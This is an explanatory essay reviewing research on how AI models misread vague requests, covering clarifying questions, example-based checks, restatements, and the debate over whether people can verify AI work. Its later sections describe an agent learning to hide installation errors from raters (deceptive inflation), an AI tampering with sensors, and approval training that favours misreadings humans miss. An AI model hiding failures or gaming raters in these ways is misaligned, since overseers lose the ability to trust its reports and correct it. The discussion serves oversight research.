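Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, made this argument and examined how a model trained on such ratings behaves. An AI classifier labelled more than 23% of 600 requests to an open chatbot project as missing a detail that a good answer needed. One user asked for places to park near 72nd Street without naming the city. GPT-4 usually answered such requests directly.

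The researchers then simulated users who wanted a film that met up to four conditions but might mention only some of them. They scored the chatbot by the share of conditions its recommendations satisfied. A chatbot that began by asking up to three questions scored zero on its first turn, but by its second it scored much higher than one that answered directly, especially when the user had mentioned at most one condition. The opening questions were also shorter than the direct answers. Telling GPT-4 to ask questions only when an important detail was missing achieved much of the same benefit.

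These simulated users always gave truthful answers, whereas real users may ignore the question or leave. The study didn't train models on different kinds of ratings, so its explanation of why GPT-4 rarely asked questions is a plausible conjecture.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested a remedy. Their method judges a reply by where it leads:

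1. The model writes several possible replies to an ambiguous question.
2. Simulated users, each with a different answer in mind, respond to any clarifying questions.
3. The model gives each user a final answer.
4. The reply that leads the most users to the answer they expected wins. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

The researchers trained three small models to ask clarifying questions, then trained them further in one of two ways. One used an existing reward model, which had learned from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The other used the outcomes of the simulated conversations. The table gives each model's F1 score on 1,960 factual questions. F1 combines the share of expected answers a model gave with the share of its answers that were correct, and a perfect score is 100.

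| Model | No further training | Trained on single replies | Trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Training on outcomes added about five to seven points, while the reward model for single replies sometimes added nothing. The comparison somewhat favours training on outcomes, because that method used the answer each user expected, which the reward model did not have. The study shows that later turns contain useful information, but because it had no human raters, it does not show that people undervalue questions when they can't see those turns.

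All the models in the table asked a question every time. Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so about 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random. Its choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% for random choices.

AI judges that score single replies may discourage questions too. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues had an AI judge score replies to underspecified requests, replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10 and clarifying questions averaged 6.94. The higher score for covering several readings isn't necessarily a mistake, since that is often a good response. But they also found six vague requests in an existing benchmark where one of the models had asked for clarification, and the model that asked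 lost five of the six comparisons. A developer who wanted good scores would have a reason to train a model not to ask.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) reviews several methods for teaching models to ask clarifying questions and observes that models still seldom ask them. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) scores whole conversations, with penalties for wrong assumptions and for repeated or irrelevant questions. The penalty for irrelevant questions starts low and rises as the user reveals more, because a fixed penalty would push models back towards making assumptions.

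### Guessing what someone else wanted

Showing raters the later turns doesn't help if they still don't know what the user meant. Herlihy and colleagues point out that raters may be unable to infer this from the request, and that their guesses may differ from what real users want. People read the same words differently. Zhang, Knox and Choi used a set of real Google searches, each answered from Wikipedia by up to five people. In the part reserved for testing during development, 42% of the searches received more than one distinct answer, although some differed only in format.

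Disagreement among raters at least suggests that a request is ambiguous. The ambiguity is harder to notice when all the raters make the same guess. Suppose 70% of the people who ask for "the average rental price per day" want the figure for a typical film, and 30% want the shop's earnings. Raters who sensibly go with the likelier meaning will all choose $2.00, so no filter removes the pair and the reward model learns that $2.00 is right. The 30% who wanted the shop's earnings will then get an answer based on a subtly wrong reading.

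AI judges that have information about the user aren't much better at guessing which reply the user prefers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge saw the request, both replies and some personal details about the user, and predicted which reply the user strongly preferred 59.6% of the time. Existing reward models averaged 58.8%. Both also chose personalised replies much more often than users did. A reward model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%. That is close to how consistent the users themselves were, since they repeated 74% of their strong preferences three days later. So ratings from the people who made the requests can teach a model something about what such people want.

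## Which ways of asking make a wrong reading easier to spot?

Better ratings might reduce misreadings, but users would still have to catch the ones that remain. In most of the checking experiments, people had to compare a finished plan, query or assertion with a goal and spot any mismatch themselves. A system could make that easier by picking an example for which the possible readings give different results, asking about the detail that matters most, showing several readings side by side, or restating its work in plainer language. Of these methods, well-chosen examples have the best evidence from human users, though it comes from only 15 programmers.

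### Examples on which the readings disagree

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a method that asks programmers about examples before showing them any code. One request in the paper, from a standard set of programming problems, is for a function that returns true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The official solution accepts exactly two sequences, so it accepts "aa_bb" and rejects "aa_bb_cc". But the wording doesn't rule out three sequences, and AI models write plausible programs that accept both strings. A programmer who tries such a program on "aa_bb" will see it work.

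TiCoder goes through these steps:

1. The model writes many candidate programs and many tests. A test is an input with a claimed output, such as "aa_bb_cc" giving true.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It picks the test that comes closest to splitting the programs in half, and asks the user whether the claimed output is right.
4. The user answers yes, no, or that the function isn't meant to handle such an input. In one version, a user who says no also supplies the right output.
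5. TiCoder removes the programs that conflict with the answer, then returns to step 3 until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests.
6. It shows the user the remaining programs and the tests they approved.

The rule in step 3 is simple. If *p* of the remaining programs give the claimed output and *f* give a different one, the test scores

min(*p*, *f*)/max(*p*, *f*)

A test that splits the programs evenly scores 1, and a test on which they all agree scores 0. An even split lets TiCoder discard half the programs whichever way the user answers.

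Fakhoury and colleagues illustrate this with three programs. Program 1 has two faults, accepting a capital letter at the start and accepting more than two sequences. Program 2 has only the second fault, and Program 3 is correct.

| Claimed output | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string with a capital letter gives true | Agrees | Disagrees | Disagrees | 1/2 |
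| "aa_bb_cc" gives true | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb" gives true | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | 0 |

If the user says no to "aa_bb_cc", only the right program remains. "aa_bb", the example a programmer would probably try first, scores zero because it doesn't distinguish between the programs. The model's own tests would be a poor substitute for the user here, because Program 1, the worst program, passes all three, so TiCoder ranks it first before the user has answered anything.

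### The study of 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 programmers, some from Microsoft and some doctoral students, three tasks each, with a different assistant for each task. In every task, the programmer had to find the correct program among five. The other four contained real mistakes made by GPT-3.5. One assistant only showed the five programs. The other two first asked about two tests and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. One of these asked participants to approve or reject a claimed output, and the other asked them to supply the output themselves.

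| | No tests | Approving or rejecting outputs | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not. Both kinds of test significantly reduced the reported load.

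Some of the improvement comes from having fewer programs to check. People who answered the tests correctly had three or four programs left, so a random pick would have been right 25 to 33% of the time instead of 20%. That increase is much too small to explain the whole improvement. The tests also gave people concrete examples to reason about. One participant without tests couldn't explain what they found confusing about an "increasing contiguous subsequence" until they made up the example 1, 2, 4, 1. Others without tests ran only the programs that already looked right to them.

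The method's weakness is that one wrong answer removes every right program, because a right program always gives the right output and so conflicts with the wrong answer. The user then sees a short list of wrong programs that all match their answers, and can avoid accepting one only by rejecting the whole list. Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a test they are unsure about.

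The same paper reports large gains with simulated users, who answered without mistakes because they used the official solution. On one set of problems, the first program that GPT-4-32k offered was right 67% of the time with no questions, 82% after one yes-or-no question and 84% after five. These figures are an upper limit for real users. Stopping early seems best, because the first question brought most of the gain and each further one risks losing all the right programs.

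### Questions that would change the result

TiCoder's rule counts how many programs a question could eliminate, but not how much the user cares about the difference between them. Decision theory has a measure for this, called the *value of information*. It is the best result the system can expect after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the best result it can expect now. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* writes it as

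*V*(*a* | *h*) = E[max E[*U*(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o*]] − max E[*U*(*y*) | *h*]

Here *a* is the question, *h* the conversation so far, *o* the user's answer and *y* a result the system could produce. *U*(*y*) is how much that result is worth to the user, and E is the average over whatever is uncertain. Each "max" means choosing the best available *y*.

Suppose the rental assistant gives a 70% chance that the analyst wants the figure for a typical film and a 30% chance that they want the shop's earnings. The right figure is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Giving the typical-film figure without asking is worth 0.7 on average. Asking a question that always gets a true answer raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.3. If the analyst answers wrongly 10% of the time, the average is 0.9 and the gain falls to 0.2.

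But if the assistant starts out 95% sure that the analyst means the typical film, the same question is worth nothing. Even after the analyst says "the shop's earnings", the typical-film reading is about twice as likely (0.095 to 0.045), so no answer would change what the assistant does. A question about the number of decimal places is worth very little, because the analyst can use the figure either way. The formula also leaves out the effort of answering, so a question can have a positive value and still not be worth asking.

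The value of a clarifying question depends on what the user will do with the result. The researchers imagine someone who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table matters more.

A system can't look up these values, so the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict them. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and had the model question a simulated user who knew the full description. They rewarded the model for the share of hidden details it recovered. With one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78% and the untrained model 28%. Without questions, the trained model recovered 14% and the untrained model 15%, so the training improved the model's questions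 and not its guesses.

The researchers then compared the two models in a study with 76 people, who each completed six sessions, for a total of 456. In each session, they looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image that would match it, and answered as many questions as they were willing to, up to 15. The table shows averages per session. Similarity is measured against the original photograph or its description, and 1 is a perfect match.

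| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the exchange | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

After adjustment for the photograph and the number of answers, the trained model's advantage in similarity score was 0.034 for descriptions (95% interval 0.016 to 0.052) and 0.014 for images (0.005 to 0.024). People got roughly twice the improvement from fewer questions with the trained model, but the improvement was small in absolute terms, and similarity scores don't measure whether anyone liked the image more. The trained model's questions were also about 21 words longer on average, so they took more reading.

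Participants in this study had no chance to accept or reject the assistant's reading, because they never saw the description it wrote from their answers and the image appeared only at the end. The result shows that better questions lead to fewer misreadings, but the study didn't test whether they make misreadings easier to spot. It also shows that people leave out a lot even when they know exactly what they want. Participants could look at the photograph the whole time, and their requests were already fairly long (a median of 74 words), but good questions still brought out details they had omitted.

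### Putting the readings side by side

When a system asks which averaging method to use, the analyst has to work out how each would affect the result. The system can instead do both calculations. Xu and colleagues propose a method for this called Decide-Then-Answer. The model first lists the readings of a request, writing each out as a complete request. If there is only one, it answers that. Otherwise it answers up to four readings separately, runs all the queries and merges any with identical results. The user sees one answer, with the others as alternatives. For G-rated films, the analyst would see $0.668 per day under one averaging method and $0.597 under the other, with a sentence explaining the difference.

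The method returned every known reading more often than a system that gives a single answer, as commercial assistants do. The gain was 29 percentage points on the ambiguous questions in AMBROSIA, an existing collection, and 63 points on the researchers' own open requests. The 63-point gain is less impressive than it sounds, because each of those requests has two readings that need different queries, so a system that returns one query always scores zero. An ordinary prompt that lets the model return several queries at once is a fairer comparison.

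| Requests with every known reading returned | One query | Several queries from one prompt | Decide-Then-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open requests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 58% | 70% |
| Open requests, GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 42% | 56% |
| AMBROSIA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10% | 29% | 36% |
| AMBROSIA, GPT-6 Sol | 9% | 20% | 41% |

The gains on that comparison are between 7 and 21 points. Precision on clear requests did not fall, because the first step usually produced no questions about them.

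Xu and colleagues also estimated that the method would need 35 to 41 fewer messages from the user per 100 requests than a system that asks a clarifying question. But the user in this experiment was a simulation that always recognised the intended reading and reported when it was missing. The estimate therefore leaves out the difficulty that people had in the checking experiments. Xu and colleagues have not yet shown that real analysts would pick the right figure from the two.

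After the user picks a reading, many systems rewrite the request to include the choice. In tests with four models, keeping the original wording and adding one clause produced the right query 81% of the time, while two common ways of rewriting the request did 8.5 and 10.5 points worse. When the rewriting caused the failure, it had lost the user's choice in only 12% of cases. Usually it had dropped something else, such as a formula or a column. The rewrite could therefore introduce a new misreading in a part of the request that was never in doubt.

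Saparina and Lapata trained a small model to list the possible readings of a question, with an answer for each. It found every known reading for 74% of ambiguous database questions similar to those in its training, 49% of those in a different collection, and 61% of ambiguous questions in conversations. It also raised many false alarms. When a conversational question had only one meaning, 41% of the answers the model gave were correct.

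Three people judged whether each stated reading matched the answer beside it, and they said it did about 90% of the time. A wrong answer is easier to reject when the reading behind it is stated accurately than when it isn't stated at all. But the judges weren't choosing a reading they wanted, so the test can't show whether listing the readings would help someone notice a misreading.

### Menus instead of conversation

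Lists of complete readings become unmanageable when a request leaves several choices open. Five two-way choices make 32 readings. In *ARCS*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) suggest *structured disambiguation*, which gives the user a separate short menu for each ambiguous phrase, so five choices need five menus. For "How many GitHub issues are opened in 2025?", a menu would let the user count only new issues or include reopened ones. For a phrase like "high transaction amount", where no list could cover every possibility, the user would set a threshold with a slider. The user could also dismiss an irrelevant menu. The query and its results update after each selection, so the user can compare readings.

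In *conversational* disambiguation, the system asks "What do you mean by opened?" and the user has to put the answer into words. With a menu, the user only has to recognize the right answer, which Hu and colleagues expect to be quicker and less tiring. They also propose measuring effort in their benchmark by counting each word fragment a user reads as a tenth of one they write. This assumes that reading takes little effort. But a menu is only easy to read if its options differ in an obvious way, and the options for a subtle misreading usually don't.

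Finding the right menus is hard for current models. With simulated users who knew the intended meaning, GPT-6 Sol ended up with the right query 51% of the time. The open model gpt-oss-120b was right in 52% of tasks when the researchers told it how to settle every ambiguity, but in only 26% when it had to find the ambiguities and ask. It found every ambiguity and all the possible readings in 17% of tasks. This isn't easy for people either, as the researchers needed an average of two and a half hours per question to write down the ambiguities, the readings and the matching queries.

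They also left some choices out of the menus on purpose. Whether to include ties and how to round numbers would come up in almost every request, so they suggest settling these once as a general convention. That would spare users a lot of questions, but anyone who hadn't read the convention would again have the choice made for them without being told.

### Plainer restatements

A restatement in simple language should let people check how an AI has read their request, even if they can't read the code. *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (Eyal, Bachar and colleagues, 2023) introduces a notation that breaks a database query into short numbered steps. To answer which official language people speak in the country whose head of state is Beatrix, the steps find that country, list the languages of all countries, keep the official ones, and match the two results.

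Four software engineers with at least five years' experience judged whether complex queries matched the questions behind them. They were right 67% of the time with the numbered steps and 34% with ordinary SQL. Splitting the results by type of query changes how much the steps seem to help with spotting errors.

| | Numbered steps | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Right queries accepted | 79% | 25% |
| Wrong queries accepted | 47% | 50% |
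| Average time | 123 seconds | 132 seconds |

The steps made the engineers much more willing to accept right queries, but they still accepted almost as many wrong ones as before. Their approval did become more informative. With SQL, they accepted wrong queries twice as often as right ones, so approval was a sign that a query was wrong. With the steps, approval lowered the odds of an error by about 40%. However, each percentage is based on roughly 20 judgements, and the overall difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

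*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal language that reads almost like English. The system, Astrogator, is for programs that configure remote computers. For example, a request to copy a file from one location to another could mean copying it within the remote machine, from the user's machine to the remote one, or from the remote machine to the user's. The researchers meant the first, but all six AI models they tried copied the file from the user's machine. In the formal language, the request has to say "remote" or "controller" (the user's machine) before each location, so the choice is visible in the text that the user confirms.

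Once the user has confirmed the text, a program can check the AI's code against it. On 21 tasks, this check verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. The check assumes that the confirmed text is what the user meant, so these rates don't measure how often people catch misreadings. The language avoids technical names that users may not know, and the system can list what a program assumes beyond the text, such as that certain software is already installed. Both features should help users, but English-like wording doesn't guarantee that people will judge the text correctly. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people liked English rules best but judged them no more accurately than formulas.

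### Restating the work without seeing the request

People tend to find what they expect in a restatement, and so do AI models. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by dividing the work between two models. The first translates a formal specification back into English without seeing the original request. The second compares that English with the request without seeing the specification. In one example, the request is to remove the front element of a list. The first model reports that the specification keeps "all elements except the last one", and the second notices that this removes the last element instead of the first.

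The researchers tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. A third of the specifications were harmless rewrites, so the model couldn't do well just by detecting edits. The researchers compared claimcheck with a single model that saw both texts and had the same advice about which differences matter. The figures below, partly calculated from the published averages, are for the two languages with the most varied errors.

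| | Wrong specifications accepted | Right specifications rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, single model | 7.7% | 14.4% |
| Dafny, claimcheck | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| Lean, single model | 4.1% | 29.5% |
| Lean, claimcheck | 11.6% | 12.6% |

On Dafny, claimcheck rejected fewer correct specifications and accepted fewer wrong ones. On Lean, it rejected far fewer correct specifications but accepted nearly three times as many wrong ones. The paper's headline measure averages accuracy on correct and wrong specifications, so it rose by almost five points on Lean, even though claimcheck could well be a worse safeguard against misreadings there.

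Hiding the request from the first model helped. When Amster and colleagues let that model see the request, claimcheck missed 6 to 9 percentage points more of the wrong specifications, presumably because the translations drifted towards what was requested. The advantage over using a single model shrank as the judging model got stronger. In a version where the judge also saw the specification, the advantage almost disappeared for the best model they tried.

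The experiment involved only models, but it suggests that a restatement for users should describe the work rather than paraphrase the request. This would help most with long or complicated work. Xu and colleagues found that models already accurately describe what they did for short database queries.

However, comparing the translation with the request can't catch every misreading. If claimcheck translated the query behind the $2.00 figure as "the average of each film's daily price", the second model would correctly find no conflict with "the average rental price per day", so only the analyst could catch the misreading.

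### What asking costs

All these methods take up some of the user's limited attention. In the image study, people could answer 15 questions and earn a bonus for a good match, but they stopped after a median of three, perhaps because they felt they had said enough or were bored. A system that leaves its most important question until fifth will often not get to ask it. When simulated users let the trained model decide when to stop, it asked too few questions and recovered fewer of the hidden details.

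Fatigue affects the quality of answers as well as their number. The testers who reviewed commands for Anthropic's coding agent approved more of the dangerous ones as a session went on. Repeated menus about trivial choices could likewise make people less careful with an important one. Answering questions can also make people less careful later, as with the shoppers who checked recommendations less closely after stating their preferences.

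Another drawback is *anchoring*, in which a suggested answer influences a person's own. One of the TiCoder tasks was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Every participant agreed when the assistant claimed the output was 0, but when participants had to supply the output themselves, half said 0 and half said 3, the first gap inside the list.

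The suggestion helped only because it was right. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have caught the error if the assistant had claimed 3. Some of those who agreed with 0 probably hadn't worked it out themselves. But every participant who saw the false claim that "Hello_world" should count as lowercase rejected it. The capital letter plainly breaks the rule, whereas 3 is a tempting mistake. Anchoring on the assistant's suggestion is therefore likely to do the most harm when errors are subtle, and those are the errors the method is supposed to reveal.

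A system can make its question less leading by showing two outputs and asking which is right. Unlike "Is $2.00 right?", the question "Should the answer be $2.00 or $1.50?" doesn't favour either figure, though people may still lean towards the first one. Asking users to supply the output themselves removes the suggestion, but it improved the programmers' accuracy less.

Finally, a list of options may leave out the right one. Decide-Then-Answer left out at least one known reading for 30 to 44% of the researchers' open requests and for about 60% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions. A simulated user who doesn't see their reading asks for it, which takes one more message. A real user may assume that a list of two readings is complete, especially if they hadn't realised that the request was ambiguous. They would then choose the closer of two wrong readings and think they had made an informed decision.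 An "other" box helps people who know what is missing, but for everyone else an incomplete list could be worse than a single answer, because the list suggests that the system has considered the alternatives.

### Trying these methods on people's own goals

The participants in these human tests did not choose their own goals. The programmers and the engineers judged code and queries against written tasks. Participants in the image study came closest to choosing, since they wrote their own requests and decided when to stop, but the photograph determined their goal. The tests of Decide-Then-Answer and *ARCS* described here used simulated users, and the tests of claimcheck and Astrogator measured only how well software checks other software.

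In the TiCoder study, the original request left open whether "aa_bb_cc" should count, but participants worked from a clearer version that asked for two sequences and a single underscore, so they could look up the answer to each test. Someone who had written the original request might never have thought about a third sequence, and would have to decide when they saw the example.

That could make examples more useful in real work than in the experiment, because they would bring up choices the person didn't know they were making. It could also make the first suggestion more influential, since there would be no written task to check it against. Someone who decides that "aa_bb_cc" should count because the assistant suggested it will then approve a program that accepts it, and the program will pass every test they approved.

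## What happens when the person cannot judge what they are shown?

Better questions and clearer examples help people who can tell whether a result is right when they see it. But AI agents increasingly produce work that is too long or too technical for people to judge. Suppose the owner of the film rental shop asks an agent to "set prices so that we earn more without annoying our regulars". The agent writes several thousand lines of pricing software, and the owner approves it after being shown a one-page summary and next week's price list.

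The argument for relying on that approval has four premises:

1. The owner knows what they want, or will know it when they see it.
2. If the agent has misread the request, the difference shows in what the owner sees.
3. The owner can work out what the difference will lead to.
4. Nothing in the agent's training or design favours misreadings that the owner tends to miss.

If all four are true, an owner who looks carefully will catch any misreading that matters to them. But any one can be false while the others are true.

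The owner may never have decided whether a regular is someone who rents every week or someone who joined 20 years ago. In that case, the agent's definition doesn't contradict anything the owner had in mind, and they may adopt it, as people often do when they haven't settled what they want. Something has to make the owner choose a definition, and showing them more of the software wouldn't do that.

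Or the owner may be certain that "regulars" means long-standing members, while the agent defines them by how often they rent. If the summary reads "regulars keep their current prices" and the price list is the same under both definitions, the owner can't see the mistake from what they are shown. Including the price for someone who joined in 2006 and rents twice a year would reveal it, because that person is a regular only under the owner's definition.

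Even a full statement of the rule may not be enough for the owner to see the problem. The owner reads that anyone who rents at least ten films a year keeps the old prices, which sounds generous. They don't realise that the rule raises prices for a group of retired members who come in every Friday but usually rent nothing. If someone named those customers, the owner would object at once.

Training on human approval can favour the misreadings that people accept. The same can happen when an agent drafts 20 summaries and uses a reward model to pick the one people are most likely to approve.

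The check can fail often even when each premise usually holds. Suppose the owner has a definite preference in 80% of misreadings, can see the difference in 80%, and can follow its consequences in 80%. If these are independent, all three hold for only 51% of misreadings (0.8³), so even a perfectly careful owner could catch at most 51%. If the agent also learns what the owner approves, a growing share of its misreadings will be ones the owner can't catch.

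### Is checking easier than producing?

Many hopes for overseeing advanced AI depend on people being able to check work they couldn't have done themselves. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the examples of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check, and a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to code but which anyone can quickly see is working or not.

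In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, writes that checking work is "much, much easier" than producing it in virtually every field of practical research and development. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that people couldn't check the most important things an advanced AI might propose, such as new research on making AI safe. Christiano calls that claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident".

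Perhaps his best example is computer hardware. Building a good graphics chip or a quantum computer is extremely hard, but a buyer can test one by running programs on it. He also argues that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks most of his disagreements with Christiano come from this. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he describes looking around his house at his keyboard, desk, refrigerator and other things he has bought. He expects that if he researched any of them thoroughly, he would usually find it was bad in some way he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers who don't notice a fault can't reward a company for removing it, so the fault stays.

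Wentworth's most concrete example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm air into the house through other gaps, but someone standing in front of it feels a cold breeze and is satisfied. He and Christiano have argued at length about how bad these machines really are. Wentworth expects people to be similarly satisfied with flawed work they delegate to AI, because they often don't understand what they want or know what to pay attention to.

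Commenters on Wentworth's post objected to both halves of the comparison. One said learning more about popular products mostly reveals clever features, and a buyer only needs a product worth its price, not a perfect one. Another said Christiano doesn't believe checking is easy in general and considers hiring difficult, for example, because it is hard to verify that someone is good at their job.

Christiano's post lists cases where checking would fail. An AI system might tamper with the sensors people rely on, in ways they couldn't recognise even after a very long examination. Some harmful actions might have no consequences a person could understand until many years later. And a system that learns to predict human judgements will also learn the errors in them. So the two men disagree more about how common such cases are than about whether they exist.

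The chip and the air conditioner can't settle how common such cases are, because each side picked its own examples. But Wentworth's air conditioner is the closer match for a subtly misread request. Its buyer hasn't thought of taking the temperature in the next room, just as the analyst who receives $2.00 hasn't thought of a second way to average, whereas the chip's buyer knows what to measure.

Wentworth has also used an example from mathematics, where it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program ever will. Christiano answered that someone who receives a program they can't follow can send it back and ask for a clearer one. That helps when the work is confusing, but Wentworth replied that a designer who wants to fool the checker will look for work that seems clear. A subtly wrong reading of a request seems clear even when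 nobody is trying to fool anyone, so the person has no reason to send it back.

Even experts can miss a subtle flaw. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before one of them found the mistake.

Christiano replies, more persuasively, that people only have to recognise a flaw when someone points it out, which is usually much easier than finding every flaw themselves. For example, taking the temperature in the next room is simple once someone has suggested it. This is the idea behind AI critics, but it works differently for errors and for misreadings.

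### Why correct work can still be the wrong work

Computers can already do some kinds of checking without human judgement. One is formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets a written specification. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring this into ordinary use. It doesn't matter if the AI model produces nonsense along the way, because a small, trusted program rejects every invalid proof. Someone still has to decide whether the properties the AI proved are the ones the user cared about.

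Kleppmann still counts this as progress, since writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. A commenter on Wentworth's post is gloomier, saying that expressing what you want in a formal language takes as much work as writing the program, or more. Both could be right, because they are comparing the specification with different things.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows that a program can be proved correct and still not do what the user wanted. Its example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user might want to keep one copy of each number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that appears more than once, giving 1, 3, 4. According to Lahiri, a typical AI model writes a program for the first reading, but a model could write a program for either one and prove that it has no errors.

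Software engineers call an independent source of right answers an *oracle*. Lahiri argues that a specification has no oracle except the user, because the user's intent exists only in their head.

Some automatic checks on a specification are still possible. A *sound* specification accepts correct behaviour, and a *complete* one rejects incorrect behaviour. Lahiri's method estimates soundness by checking that the specification accepts example inputs paired with their correct outputs. It estimates completeness by altering those outputs and counting how many of the altered pairs the specification rejects.

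The method found a fault in an AI-written specification for a function like "common", which returns the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but it didn't require the function to return *all* the shared elements, so an empty list would always have passed.

But the method needs examples with correct outputs, and somebody has to decide which outputs are correct. If an AI model wrote the examples for "remove duplicates" based on the same reading of the request as the specification, the specification could get a perfect score and still be wrong for the user. An automatic check can show that two statements of what someone wants are inconsistent, but not which one is right or whether both share the same misreading.

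Intent therefore differs from correctness, because even a better-informed person cannot settle what someone else meant. A colleague who knows that the analyst is preparing an income forecast has good evidence that $1.50 is the figure to use, but the analyst can overrule the colleague by saying they wanted the price of a typical film.

Users can be the only people entitled to say whether an AI has read their request correctly and still be quite likely to accept a wrong reading, as the programmers were.

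### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what happens when people rate work they can see only in part. In its main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer, and the rater judges the result from a log of the agent's commands. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If it does this and an installation fails, the log contains nothing about that installation, just as if the agent had never tried it.

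This example uses invented numbers to show what the agent learns. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 6 points to the user. A failure is worth −4 points if the user sees the error and −5 if they don't, because a hidden failure takes longer to repair. Not trying is worth 0. When the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. The table gives the average value of each approach.

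| What the agent does | True value | Value to a rater who thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely | Value to a rater who thinks it is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| Tries it and shows errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tries it and hides errors | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The less suspicious rater values an empty log at −2.5, halfway between its values for a skipped installation and a hidden failure. It values a visible error at −4, so training on this rater's judgements teaches the agent to hide errors. Only a rater who thinks a hidden failure is more than 80% likely would teach the agent to show them. In the researchers' own small simulations of this example, trained agents switched between hiding and showing errors at exactly the point the theory predicted.

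The rater in this example reads the whole log and makes a reasonable guess about what is missing. A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaved would value its work correctly on average, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

They call this fault *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent gets better ratings by making people overestimate its work. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the agent wastes effort proving it did well. In another example, a successful installation normally prints no message, so a suspicious rater assumes the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print a long, detailed log that the user would rather not see. The researchers compare this to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

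Under the paper's assumptions, if training produces behaviour that looks best to raters but isn't, that behaviour must have at least one of these two faults compared with the best behaviour. The assumptions include unlimited ratings and a simple formula for how people choose. The researchers consider these assumptions generous and expect real training to be at least as bad.

One possible remedy is to give the training method information about what raters could see and what they would infer from it. In four small tests, this led to the best behaviour three times, though the researchers attributed one of those results to luck. It failed when a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. The ratings therefore couldn't show which of the two behaviours people preferred, and collecting more of them wouldn't have helped.

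Ratings of responses to vague requests can have the same gap. If the shop's owner only sees price lists that are identical under both definitions of a regular, the agent can't learn which definition they prefer, however many lists they approve.

Systems meant to avoid silent choices risk overjustification. An agent that loses approval whenever it leaves something unexplained may learn to attach three pages of assumptions to every price list. Those pages would include the definition of a regular, but the owner would probably stop reading before reaching it.

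### Help from critics and debates

If people can recognise a flaw more easily than they can find one, another AI system could find possible flaws for them to check. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, makes this case in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. A person can't reliably find all the subtle bugs in a large codebase. But if a second model points to a possible bug, the person can much more easily judge whether it is real.

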